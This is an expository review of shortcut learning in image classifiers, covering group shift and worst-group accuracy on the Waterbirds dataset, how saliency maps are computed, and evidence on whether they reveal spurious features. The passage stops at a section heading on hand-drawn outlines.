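# Using saliency to find and suppress spurious features in classifiers, and what it does for robustness to distribution shift

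## Spurious features, group shift and the Waterbirds test

Nearly all image classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn to label pictures from a large set of labelled examples. The examples often leave open which property of the picture the network should use. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grass, then grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. A network that relies on the grass will do well on similar pictures but badly on a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many such failures. In one, a network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

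A *spurious feature*, or *shortcut*, is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably under the conditions of use. A *core feature* determines the label and keeps predicting it when conditions change. A feature can be any property of the input that a model could pick up, and not all spurious features are image backgrounds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, list several others, including words like "never", which often accompany the label "contradiction" in a data set of sentence pairs, and the chest drain visible in most X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, which is used to treat the condition.

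Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, put the distinction formally. They split the input $x$ into a core part $x^c$ and a spurious part $x^s$, and compare the distribution of each part, given the label $y$, between training and testing:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y).$$

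On this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. Grass is a good cue for a farmer whose cows never leave the meadow, but it is spurious if the classifier has to find cows anywhere. The training data don't contain this information, so someone has to state the conditions of use before a feature can be called spurious.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the point with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In their training pictures, the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, the moons sit at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. A model can therefore solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels, or position. All three rules also work on any test set from the same source, so a conventional test cannot show which one a model has learned. A simple fully connected network learned the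 position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied the position.

### Why ordinary training picks up the shortcut

The standard way to train a classifier is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

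Here $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ measures how wrong its answer is on one example. ERM minimizes the average of $\ell$, so the network can learn to rely on any feature that lowers that average, whether it comes from the bird or the lake behind it. Researchers compare nearly every remedy for shortcuts against ERM.

This explains why a model trained with ERM can learn a shortcut, but not why it would learn one instead of the core feature. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly and the shortcut predicts it 95% of the time, using the core feature eventually gives a lower loss. The usual explanation is that the shortcut is easier to learn, so the model learns it first.

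LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this. Their inputs are strings of $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $+1$ when the first two coordinates differ and $-1$ when they agree, so neither is informative alone and a network has to combine them. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label in a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the examples. They train a two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small corrections, each computed on a random batch of examples. After a very short initial phase, the weight on the shortcut grows exponentially fast and overtakes everything else. The network soon classifies the majority of examples with a wide margin. Those examples then produce little further correction, so learning slows and the two-coordinate rule stays suppressed.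 As $d$ grows, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens with roughly enough examples to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem covers an extreme case, in which the share of exceptions $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. For a constant share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence, but it is more encouraging. The network seems to learn the true rule eventually, though it retains the shortcut.

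A still simpler model gives a condition that one can check by hand. Let $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ be the strengths of the core and spurious signals, and $\alpha$ the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the shortcut grows faster at the start of training exactly when

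$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c.$$

With 95% agreement, the factor $2\alpha-1$ is 0.9, so the classifier at first relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the shortcut's signal is more than about 1.11 times as strong. In that case, the expected loss on the exceptions rises from the start of training, while the loss on the majority falls.

Nobody can read $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ directly off real photographs. Barsbey and colleagues note that the literature has no agreed definition of an easy feature. Some researchers use the term "availability", which *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews, for whatever makes a model likely to use a feature apart from how well it predicts. Models can prefer an available feature even when another predicts better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports networks that relied on a few coarse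 image patterns even though the many fine ones predicted the label better.

How strongly a model relies on the easy feature also depends on choices unrelated to the shortcut itself, such as the amount of data, the learning rate and the optimiser. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the total description includes both the rule and the labels it fails to predict. A complicated rule therefore shortens the total only once the data set is large enough. Barsbey and colleagues find that larger learning rates make models more robust to shortcuts. In experiments on handwritten digits with an added pixel that gave away the label, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that SGD did better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon, which learns both features at about the same time, did better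 when the pixel was bright.

A model that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues took networks trained by ERM and retrained only the last layer, from scratch, on a small set in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. On most of their data sets, the retrained networks performed about as well as networks trained specifically for robustness. They conclude that ERM learns the core feature well enough but gives it too little weight in the last layer. This is in tension with the suppression that LaBonte and Muthukumar proved, but the settings differ a good deal. Izmailov and colleagues mostly start from pretrained networks, and their data contain a fixed share of exceptions. Their finding is also more hopeful for anyone who wants to suppress a shortcut, because the model can then use the core feature instead.

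### Group shift and worst-group accuracy

A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model trains on and the data people later test or use it on. The term covers anything from a new camera to a new continent. Most research on shortcuts studies one narrow kind, called a *group shift*. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, so cows on grass are one group and cows on sand are another. In a group shift, the same groups occur in both sets of data, but in different proportions.

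Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this precise. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples within group $g$, then the training data are one mixture of the $P_g$, and the test data may be any other mixture, with weights $q_g$ that add up to one. A model that scores accuracy $A_g$ on each group then has overall accuracy

$$\sum_g q_g A_g \;\geq\; \min_g A_g.$$

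The right-hand side is the *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group it classifies least accurately. Accuracy cannot fall below this value under any group shift, and it equals this value when the test set contains only the worst group. This is why the field focuses on worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also proposed training for it directly with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss.

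The guarantee holds only if the examples within each group stay the same. One data set that Izmailov and colleagues use has satellite images from before 2016 for training and from 2016 and 2017 for testing. Buildings and cameras may change between the two periods, and reweighting the older images cannot reproduce those changes. The guarantee also does not cover a combination that is missing from the groups altogether.

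### The construction of Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds data set to study group shift under controlled conditions, and it has become a standard test of remedies for shortcut learning. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 collection (CUB), which has photographs labelled by species and a pixel-accurate outline of each bird. Seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds.

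Sagawa and colleagues cut out each bird along its outline and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset. Water scenes show an ocean or a natural lake, and land scenes show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. They divided each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation set, used to choose settings, and in the test set. The species is the core feature, and the background is the spurious feature. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) gives the counts for all three sets.

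| Group | Training | Validation | Test | A background-only classifier is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | always right |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | always wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | always right |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | |

A classifier that uses only the background would label every forest image "landbird" and every water image "waterbird". On the training set, it would classify 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of 4,795 images correctly, which is 95%. It would misclassify all 240 others, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. On the test set, it would classify 2,255 + 642 = 2,897 of 5,794 images correctly, exactly half, and its worst-group accuracy would again be 0%.

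The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about seven to two. A classifier that always answers "landbird" is therefore right on 78% of the test images, well ahead of the one that uses only the background. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Papers calculate average accuracy on Waterbirds in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues, and Izmailov and colleagues, compute the accuracy on each test group and weight the groups by their share of the *training* set, to estimate performance on data like the training data. With this weighting, the background-only classifier has an average test accuracy of 95%, compared with 50% for the plain average over the test images. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, use the plain average because some of their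 experiments test on groups that are absent from training. Two papers can therefore report very different averages for the same model, although its worst-group accuracy is the same under both methods.

Real networks rely partly on the bird and partly on the background. An ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence had a weighted average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the gap did not appear in the training accuracy. Because there are so few exceptions, a large network can fit each one individually and still use the background to classify new images.

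The two smallest test groups hold 642 images each. At around 91% accuracy, the standard error for each group is about 1.1 percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. A difference of a point or so between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### The suppression pipeline and the information it needs

Methods that use saliency to suppress shortcuts follow the same four steps, though some merge two of them. First, they compute a *saliency* (or *attribution*) score for each input feature or internal unit, which estimates how much the model's output depends on it and is often computed from gradients. Second, a person or a procedure decides which high-scoring features are spurious. On Waterbirds, the model should rely on the beak rather than the lake, but the scores alone can't be used to make that distinction. Third, the developer suppresses the spurious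 features by adding a penalty to the training loss for relying on them, erasing or replacing those parts of the input, or removing the internal units that respond to them. Finally, the developer tests the model under distribution shift, because a model that has switched from one shortcut to another can still do well on data like the training data.

Deciding what is spurious requires information beyond the ordinary labels, and methods differ greatly in how much they are given. Some use *group labels*, which record each image's background as well as its bird. Group DRO needs them for the whole training set. The last-layer retraining that Izmailov and colleagues use needs them only for a smaller held-out set, from which it draws equal numbers of images from each group. Group labels identify the images that break the link between bird and background, but they don't identify which pixels are spurious.

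Other methods use *annotation masks*, which mark the pixels or words in each example that are relevant to the label, or those that are irrelevant. The process of constructing Waterbirds also produces exact masks. Elsewhere people have to draw them, although coarse masks may be enough. Roder and Schweighofer marked bird and background in rough patches on 287 images and trained a second network to mark the rest. Masks can also help where group labels cannot. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 exceptions to the shortcut from the training set, the methods that depend on group information did no better than ERM, while the two that separate bird from background kept most of their accuracy. But masking requires the shortcut to occupy a separate part of the input. In CelebA, a data set of celebrity faces where the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender, it is hard to see what an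 annotator would mark.

Other methods try to do without both. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains a first model by ERM, then gives the training examples it gets wrong more weight when training a second model, in the hope that these are mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. Chakraborty and colleagues instead compute a saliency map for each validation image, cluster the maps, and treat each combination of cluster and label as a guessed group. They can then pass these groups to a method that expects group labels.

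Methods described as needing no group information often use some. As Chakraborty and colleagues point out, *Just Train Twice* trains without group labels but uses them on the validation set to choose its settings. Their own method uses no group labels, but on Waterbirds it clusters validation images, and can retrain the last layer on them, from a set in which land and water backgrounds are already evenly divided. Sagawa and colleagues, who designed the dataset, acknowledged this. They wrote that a validation set would normally be a random part of the skewed training data, and that they expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier there.

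## How saliency is computed, and whether it reveals a shortcut

There are several reasonable ways to measure how much a model's output depends on each part of its input, and they can rank features differently for the same model and image.

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let $x$ be the input, a list of pixel values, and let $S(x)$ be the score of the class being examined, usually the predicted one. A *saliency map* assigns a number to each pixel or region of $x$.

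### Five ways to score an input

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, collect the formulas for the main methods that use gradients. The simplest is the *input gradient*,

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}.$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel value changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Maps usually show only the absolute value of each entry. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the entries together, so a map takes one forward pass and one backward pass however many pixels the image has.

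*Gradient times input* multiplies each entry by the pixel's own value:

$$E_{\text{grad}\odot\text{input}}(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x}.$$

For a model that is close to linear, multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value estimates how much of the score would disappear if that value were zero. This takes the same amount of computation as the gradient alone. A pixel whose value is zero always gets zero saliency, however sensitive the model is to it. Whether such a pixel is black, grey or white depends on how the developer encoded the images.

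*Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline input $\bar x$, often a black image, which stands for the absence of every feature. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-\bar x)\odot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha.$$

The entries add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$, so the map divides the whole change in the score among the pixels. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. With 50 points, the map takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

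*Grad-CAM* works with the last convolutional layer of the network instead of with pixels. That layer has many channels, and each channel $A^k$ is a coarse grid of numbers recording where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight for the channel, then adds up the weighted channels:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{CAM}}(x)=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

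Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only the regions that raise the score. Computing the map takes one forward pass and a backward pass through the layers above the chosen one. The map is coarse. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the last grid has 7 × 7 cells for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Some methods use similar gradient scores to rank the channels themselves and choose which units to remove.

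*Occlusion* uses no gradients. It covers a patch $p$ of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

$$E_{\text{occ}}(p) = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus p}).$$

Covering an image patch by patch takes one forward pass per patch, so a 224 × 224 image takes 196 passes with separate 16 × 16 patches and 50,176 pixel by pixel. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the general trade-off in the field. Methods that change the input measure the effect on the output directly but need a lot of computation, while methods that pass a signal back through the network need little but can favour low-level features such as edges.

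The tests also use two variants of the gradient. *SmoothGrad* averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image. *Guided backpropagation* sets negative values to zero at each layer during the backward pass, which gives much cleaner pictures.

### Two small examples

Suppose that a model has only two inputs, a core feature and a background feature, and computes

$$f = 2\cdot\text{core} + 3\cdot\text{background}.$$

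At the input (1, 0.1) the score is 2.3. The gradient is (2, 3), which ranks the background first. Gradient times input is (2, 0.3), which ranks the core feature first. The background contributes only 0.3 to this score because its value is small at this input, but the model is more sensitive to the background than to the core feature. If the background changes to −1, the score falls to −1, even though the core feature is as strong as before. This sensitivity matters under distribution shift, and here only the gradient shows it.

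The gradient also has a weakness, because it depends on the units. If the developer records the background in tenths, its value becomes 1 and its weight becomes 0.3. The model's behaviour and the gradient times input stay the same, but the gradient is now (2, 0.3), which ranks the core feature first.

The other example is a score that reaches a ceiling:

$$f = \min(x_1+x_2,\,1).$$

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the ceiling, so a slight change in either input has no effect and the gradient is (0, 0). Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) averages the gradient over the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The sum at each point is $2\alpha$, so the gradient is (1, 1) until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and (0, 0) after that. The average is therefore 0.5 for each input, and the two values add up to the score of 1.

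| Method | $2\cdot\text{core}+3\cdot\text{background}$ at (1, 0.1) | $\min(x_1+x_2,1)$ at (1, 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0.3) | (0, 0) | the same |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | (2, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | one forward and one backward pass per point |
| Occlusion, one input set to zero | (2, 0.3) | (0, 0) | one forward pass per patch |

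Occlusion fails in the second example too. If either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is set to zero, the other still brings the score up to the ceiling, so the score falls only when both are covered. This matters for shortcuts because the core feature and the shortcut agree in most training images. Suppose $x_1$ is the bird and $x_2$ is the water behind it, and either is enough for a confident answer. Covering the water alone then leaves the score unchanged, and occlusion misses the classifier's reliance on the water.

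### Sanity checks: does the map depend on what the model learned?

Nobody can work out the right saliency map for a real network by hand, so for years researchers judged saliency methods largely by whether the pictures looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can be misleading, because an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures very similar to those of some saliency methods.

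"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests of saliency methods. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the maps change. The paper applies this test to Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and to smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The second test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels and checks whether its maps differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. A network can memorise shuffled labels, and the paper's networks reached more than 95% accuracy on the training set, but it cannot learn any real relation between images and labels. A method whose maps stay the same in either test cannot help show what a model has learned.

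The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed: its maps did not change however many layers of the network were random.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute saliency stayed similar. Much of this similarity arises because both methods multiply by the input, and the product of an image and random numbers still looks like the image, especially when most of the image is blank. The signs of the saliency values, however, became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

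Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why edges appear. In a network with a single convolutional layer of 3 × 3 filters, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so even an untrained network of this kind produces a map that resembles the output of an edge detector.

The verdict on guided backpropagation may be too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of randomisation tests depend on the task. It used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared models trained on different objects. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this modified test. But passing doesn't show that a map is accurate, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong pixels.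 Researchers have also deliberately trained networks to give misleading maps.

### Do large gradients mark the pixels that matter?

One way to test a saliency map is to blank out pixels in order of saliency and see how quickly the classifier's score falls. Schinagl and colleagues describe this measure, called *deletion*, as widely used. But a half-blanked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone.

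Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, avoided the problem by retraining. They trained a model, ranked the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient, and made two new data sets, one keeping only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom $k$ per cent, with the rest set to zero. They then trained a new model on each and subtracted the bottom-$k$ model's accuracy from the top-$k$ model's. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference should be positive.

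The difference was positive for a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers. On pictures of clothing, the gradient ranking from the same kind of network did no better than a random ranking. For the two convolutional networks, which are closer to what people use in practice, the difference was negative when $k$ was below 40. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a ten-class version of ImageNet, a new model learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

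This test measures where the information lies, not what the original model relied on, because the new model may use features that the original ignored. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real photographs can't settle this question, and they built a data set for which the answer is known. Each image in BlockMNIST has two blocks, stacked in random order. One holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other holds a fixed square pattern that carries no information. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they relied on the digit. Yet their input gradients highlighted both blocks.

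The leakage occurred because the digit's position varied between images. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They use the term *feature leakage* for cases where the gradient for one image also highlights places where informative features occur in *other* images. They proved a version of this for a simplified data set in which the signal can appear in any of the first $d/2$ blocks of the input but never in the rest. For a very wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient has the same size on all of the first $d/2$ blocks, whichever one holds the signal, and is zero on the others.

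If this leakage happens in photographs, it could produce false evidence of a shortcut. Birds appear in different parts of different pictures, so a network that relied only on the bird might still have large gradients at background pixels where other photographs show a bird. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs with small worst-case changes, largely removed the effect and made the difference positive on all four real data sets, but most of the classifiers that people want to check for shortcuts have had only ordinary training.

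### Testing for a shortcut that someone already suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it marked one class in the training images. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes and measured the share that the model then assigned to the marked class. That share had to be more than 85% for a "shortcut model" and less than 10% for a "normal model".

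They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map for a shortcut model highlights only the shortcut. The results for the plain gradient were as follows.

| Maps compared | Tag: hands | Tag: knees | Tag: dogs | Blur: hands | Blur: knees | Blur: dogs |
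|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on marked images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Normal and shortcut models, both on marked images | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Normal and shortcut models, both on unmarked images | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The results in the top row are fairly encouraging for the tag. If a model relies on a visible tag, the tag shows up in the saliency map for an image that contains it, but the blur hardly shows up in the equivalent test.

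But the tag also shows up in the saliency map when the model ignores it. For the dog breeds, the normal model's map had a similarity of 0.76 with the ideal map for a model that relies on the tag, while the map from the model that did rely on the tag scored 0.71. Someone who saw either map would conclude that the tag was driving the prediction, and would be wrong about the normal model.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this more thoroughly. In a well-known 2019 demonstration, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the saliency maps of a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark. This is usually taken as evidence that the method exposed a shortcut. To see whether saliency maps would highlight a watermark even when it didn't help with classification, Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of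 the same 9,600 photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it, so it didn't help distinguish them. The last version had no watermarks.

The networks did learn different things. Clark and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random dog photograph as more dog-like than a random cat photograph. The confounded models' AUROC fell from 0.92 on confounded test images to 0.79 on balanced ones, while the balanced models stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

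The saliency maps barely reflected this difference. For each map, Clark and colleagues divided the average saliency inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been linked to the label in training explained at most 3%. Maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and they resembled the output of a simple edge filter.

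This is strong evidence against the five methods tested, which include integrated gradients and two forms of the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used. It doesn't cover the plain gradient or Grad-CAM, which did best in the 2018 sanity checks. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values. In the sanity checks, the signs of integrated gradients were much more sensitive to the model than the sizes, so a signed map might do somewhat better. Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark received much less saliency when bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, which fits the point about multiplying by the input.

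The two methods they left out appear in a small experiment by Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written mostly by an AI model, with working code. Two networks learned to tell cats from automobiles in CIFAR-10, using 300 training images of each. One trained on the ordinary images, and the other on a copy in which every automobile had a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner. Birchfield checked whether the highest point of each map fell inside that corner, which is about 2.4% of the image.

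| Network | Test images | Accuracy | Gradient peaks in the corner | Grad-CAM peaks in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | unmarked | 86.5% | – | – |
| Trained without squares | marked | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with squares | marked | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with squares | unmarked | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

Here both methods separate the two networks well on marked images, with no false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms for the plain gradient, but they used a different measure, and a normal model's map may highlight a tag strongly and still have its highest point elsewhere. The textbook experiment is also very easy, with one network of each kind and a shortcut that predicted every label. I would not be surprised if performance on realistic shortcuts were closer to the less favorable results.

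Some attribution methods respond to how strongly a model relies on a shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) combines saliency with an estimate of how training images influenced a prediction. In one of its CIFAR-10 experiments, a planted patch signalled "dog" in training, and the test images were ships with the same patch. The share of saliency inside the patch grew as the patch became more common in training.

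### When nobody knows what the shortcut is

All of these tests use images that contain the shortcut, and the experimenters know where to look. A developer checking a new model usually has neither advantage. If 1% of the X-rays have a hospital tag, a developer who looks at 20 maps will probably not see a tagged X-ray.

On an image without the tag, the map may show nothing unusual. Occlusion measures the effect of removing part of the image, and there is no tag to remove. Gradient times input is zero where the tag would have been if the background pixels there are zero. The plain gradient can be large in that area, but only if a slight change there affects the score. A unit that responds to the complete tag may stay inactive until most of the tag is present, and its gradient is zero while it is inactive.

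Saliency maps sometimes show a trace of the shortcut even when the square is missing. In the last row of Birchfield's results, the maps often peaked in the empty corner, and Grad-CAM's did so far more often than the gradient's. Birchfield suggests that this is because Grad-CAM averages over a whole channel, which removes noise. The square's fixed position probably helps a great deal too. Every automobile in training had the square, so an empty corner is evidence for "cat", and the network can use that corner in every image. Feature leakage would have a similar effect. If a tag moves around, or appears on only a few images of a class, there is no such fixed place to check.

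Adebayo and colleagues examined this situation by comparing the maps of normal and shortcut models on unmarked images (the bottom row of their results). They conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. Their results for guided backpropagation support this, since the similarity for the tag was 0.64 to 0.75 and the two models' maps looked much alike. For the plain gradient, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. Whether that difference could serve as a warning depends on how much the maps of two *normal* models differ.

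Their experiment with people is easier to interpret. They showed 200 participants the predictions of a dog breed classifier, with or without an explanation. About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. They all rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a shortcut model was 4. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the participants had heard about possible shortcuts. So the maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. The only median below 3 was a 2, from participants who had heard about possible shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, instead of maps.

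Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain the information even if people can't see it. They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier to decide from a map whether the model that produced it relied on a shortcut. For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones on pictures of simple shapes. They used 70 of each to train the second classifier and 30 of each to test it, so guessing would be right half the time.

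The second classifier was right for 72% to 83% of the integrated gradients maps on one data set and for at least 98% on the other. On the latter, it was almost as accurate for images that had no artefact and belonged to classes unrelated to the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues note that a person would see no obvious sign in those maps.

This shows that a shortcut can change a model's saliency maps throughout the data, including on images where the shortcut is absent. But the method cannot yet find unknown shortcuts. The second classifier learned from dozens of models with the artefact it was meant to detect, so using it required knowing the artefact in advance and training 200 models to detect it in one more.

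When a shortcut is visible and suspected, Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the map on images that contain it and for the class it signals. Because of the false alarms, it also makes sense to compare the map with one from a model known not to use the shortcut, or to remove the suspected feature and see whether the prediction changes.

### Where the model looks, and what it uses there

A saliency map has one number for each pixel or region, so it can show that the output depends on a region, but not whether it depends on the region's colour, texture, shape, sharpness or some other property.

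In the stars-and-moons task of Geirhos and colleagues, covering the object would change the score whether the model used shape, white pixels or position, so an occlusion map would highlight the object in every case. The same could happen on Waterbirds. If most waterbirds in some collection were white, a model could learn "white bird" instead of the features that distinguish the species, and its maps would still highlight the bird, as a developer would hope.

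The blurred background is a harder case. In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps mostly failed to highlight the blurred area. Even a perfect map would only have highlighted the background, and a viewer would naturally have assumed that the classifier was relying on the scenery rather than the blur.

Some shortcuts rely on features that people cannot recognise. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features involved. If sex is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, a network may use those features, and inspecting its saliency maps one at a time won't reveal the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares maps from three models: the model under test, a model trained on the same task with data in which the suspected attribute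 is balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. The method divides each image into regions, ranks the regions by average saliency, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. If the tested model's ranking is closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the tested model is probably using the attribute.

On celebrity faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the correlations between these rankings were sensitive to how strongly the attribute and the label were linked in training. The method finds the regions involved, but not which property of those regions the model uses. It works best when the shortcut's location is consistent, because combining maps over a whole data set assumes that the shortcut contributes in the same places in every image (*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, 2026). It also needs labels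 for the attribute, so someone must already suspect that attribute.

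## Deciding which salient features are spurious

Even a perfect saliency map would show only which parts of a picture a classifier uses, not whether it should use them. The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in an image network that responds to flowers, which are a core feature for "daisy" but a spurious one for "monarch butterfly". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) reports another unit, probably for mountains, that is core for "volcano" and spurious for "marmot".

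Deciding whether a salient feature is spurious therefore requires information that the saliency map doesn't contain. A person can make this judgement for each image, for each internal unit, or once for a whole data set. Some methods rely on an assumption instead.

### Outlines and boxes drawn by hand

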